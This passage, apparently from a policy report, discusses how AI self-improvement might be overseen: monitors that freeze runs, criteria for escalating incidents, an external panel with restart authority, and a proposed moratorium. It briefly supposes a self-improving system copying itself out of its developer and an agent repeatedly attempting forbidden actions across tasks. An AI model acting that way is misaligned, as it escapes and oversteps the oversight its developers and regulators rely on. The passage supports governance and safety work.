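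The decision about Astra did not settle the argument over the July models. OpenAI continued to rate GPT-5.6 Sol at High, one level below Astra. It also acknowledged that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work after release. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may have to review the action before it continues. This saves OpenAI's staff from reviewing the action, but leaves the review to the person who wants the task finished.

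### Which incidents reach the right people

Some incidents need attention from outside the company. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and applies them to ten real incidents. Assessors first exclude any incident that AI did not help to cause or that falls outside the scheme's scope. They escalate a few kinds immediately, without waiting for confirmed harm, including a developer's loss of control over a model. For the rest, they look for earlier incidents with the same root cause and consider how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, whether it is irreversible and whether a near miss revealed a wider weakness.

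Five of the ten incidents were classified as "escalate", two as "alert", which calls for support or shared information, and three as "discard". In one of the discarded cases, OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The alleged failure was in how people responded to the flag, but the case was discarded because AI had not caused the shooting. Criteria based on what AI caused can therefore miss failures of human review.

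Gomez and colleagues also point out that people miss incidents partly because most existing rules require harm to have happened already. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer may know about the theft but be unable to find out what the thief did with the weights. If a self-improving system copied itself out of the company, a report made only after harm was confirmed could come too late to be useful.

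Another weakness is that the rules treat incidents one at a time. European financial regulation requires firms to combine computer incidents that have the same root cause, and reviewers of a self-improving system could do the same. If an agent tries the same forbidden action in 30 different tasks, 30 separate reviewers might each dismiss it as a mistake. One reviewer who saw all 30 would recognise the pattern and save the others' time.

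For harms that never stop entirely, such as psychological harm among a chatbot's users, Gomez and colleagues recommend escalating when the rate changes abnormally. The same approach would work for alarms. A monitor that normally raises 109 alarms per 10,000 modifications and suddenly raises 200 has detected a change in the system, even if none of the alarms looks serious.

In this small test, the people who wrote the criteria also applied them, and Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might have judged some incidents differently. Two incidents escalated because the assessors considered many small harms together, although neither reached the required severity in any single category on the scale's numerical descriptions. The result therefore depended partly on judgement.

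### Who may stop a run and who may restart it

OpenAI both stopped its own training runs and decided when to restart them. In a December 2026 proposal written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, Ginns and colleagues separate those powers. Each monitoring system may freeze a run on its own, without waiting for a person, but only a human from an external review panel may release it. Creating a successor, or promoting one to replace the current model, always requires human approval. The panel reports to a government body and can do so without going through the company's board.

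Ginns and colleagues tried this structure on five hypothetical incidents, each based on something AI systems had done in experiments. The structure stopped three of them before they took effect. The exercise helps show how the parts should work together, but not how often real monitors would catch such behaviour or how quickly a real panel would respond.

Letting an outside panel decide when a run restarts removes a conflict of interest, because the company loses money every day the run is stopped. It also creates a bottleneck. If the monitor in the first example froze the run at every alarm, the panel would have to lift about 109 freezes for every 10,000 modifications, nearly all of them caused by false alarms. The panel would also know less about the code than the company's engineers, and might have to rely on them for explanations. This arrangement is practical only if freezes are rare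 enough for the panel to investigate each one.

How the rule on successors works in practice depends on what counts as a successor. If every new version of a harness counts, people will have to approve thousands of them. If only a new model counts, a system can change a great deal between approvals, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did while its model's weights stayed fixed.

Governments are also interested in who can order a stop. In August, American lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

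### A moratorium and the pressure of competition

Some people want to stop recursive self-improvement before anyone has to rely on such a review. During the UN General Assembly in September 2026, three organisations used AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) to call on governments to limit recursive self-improvement. Four days later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, responded to a joint statement by heads of state on controlling advanced AI with Brakel's *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026). *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for an urgent international agreement.

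The workload figures support the case for a moratorium. When flagged changes arrive four times as fast as people can read them, giving authority to a different group won't clear the backlog. A moratorium would stop new changes and give researchers time to build better monitors. It would also mean that nobody has to recognise a harmful modification among thousands of harmless ones.

Ginns and colleagues call a moratorium the obvious response, but it would work only if every leading developer in every major jurisdiction agreed to it and others could verify their compliance. They doubt that such an agreement can be reached soon, so they want an oversight system ready in case self-improvement goes ahead. The two approaches are compatible, since a moratorium would also need monitors to detect a breach and someone with the authority to decide when it should end.

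Competition could undermine either approach, since rivals may overtake a company that stops. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, it warned in its revised policy, quoted by Axios, that one developer pausing while others continued without strong safeguards could result in "a world that is less safe". The argument depends on the company that stops being more careful than those that continue, which every company has a reason to believe about itself.

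Some company leaders say they would welcome a joint slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed Dario Amodei's September call for one, according to *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026). Their agreement removes one obstacle, but each company would still need a way to check that the others had slowed down.

OpenAI's actions over the summer are some evidence that a company can sometimes stop despite competition. The company slowed down without waiting for its rivals, and said the security work had come at great cost and delayed its research. But the main pause in training lasted two weeks, and by 1 September OpenAI was preparing to release Astra. A six-month stop would be a much harder test, especially if a competitor released a stronger model in the second month.
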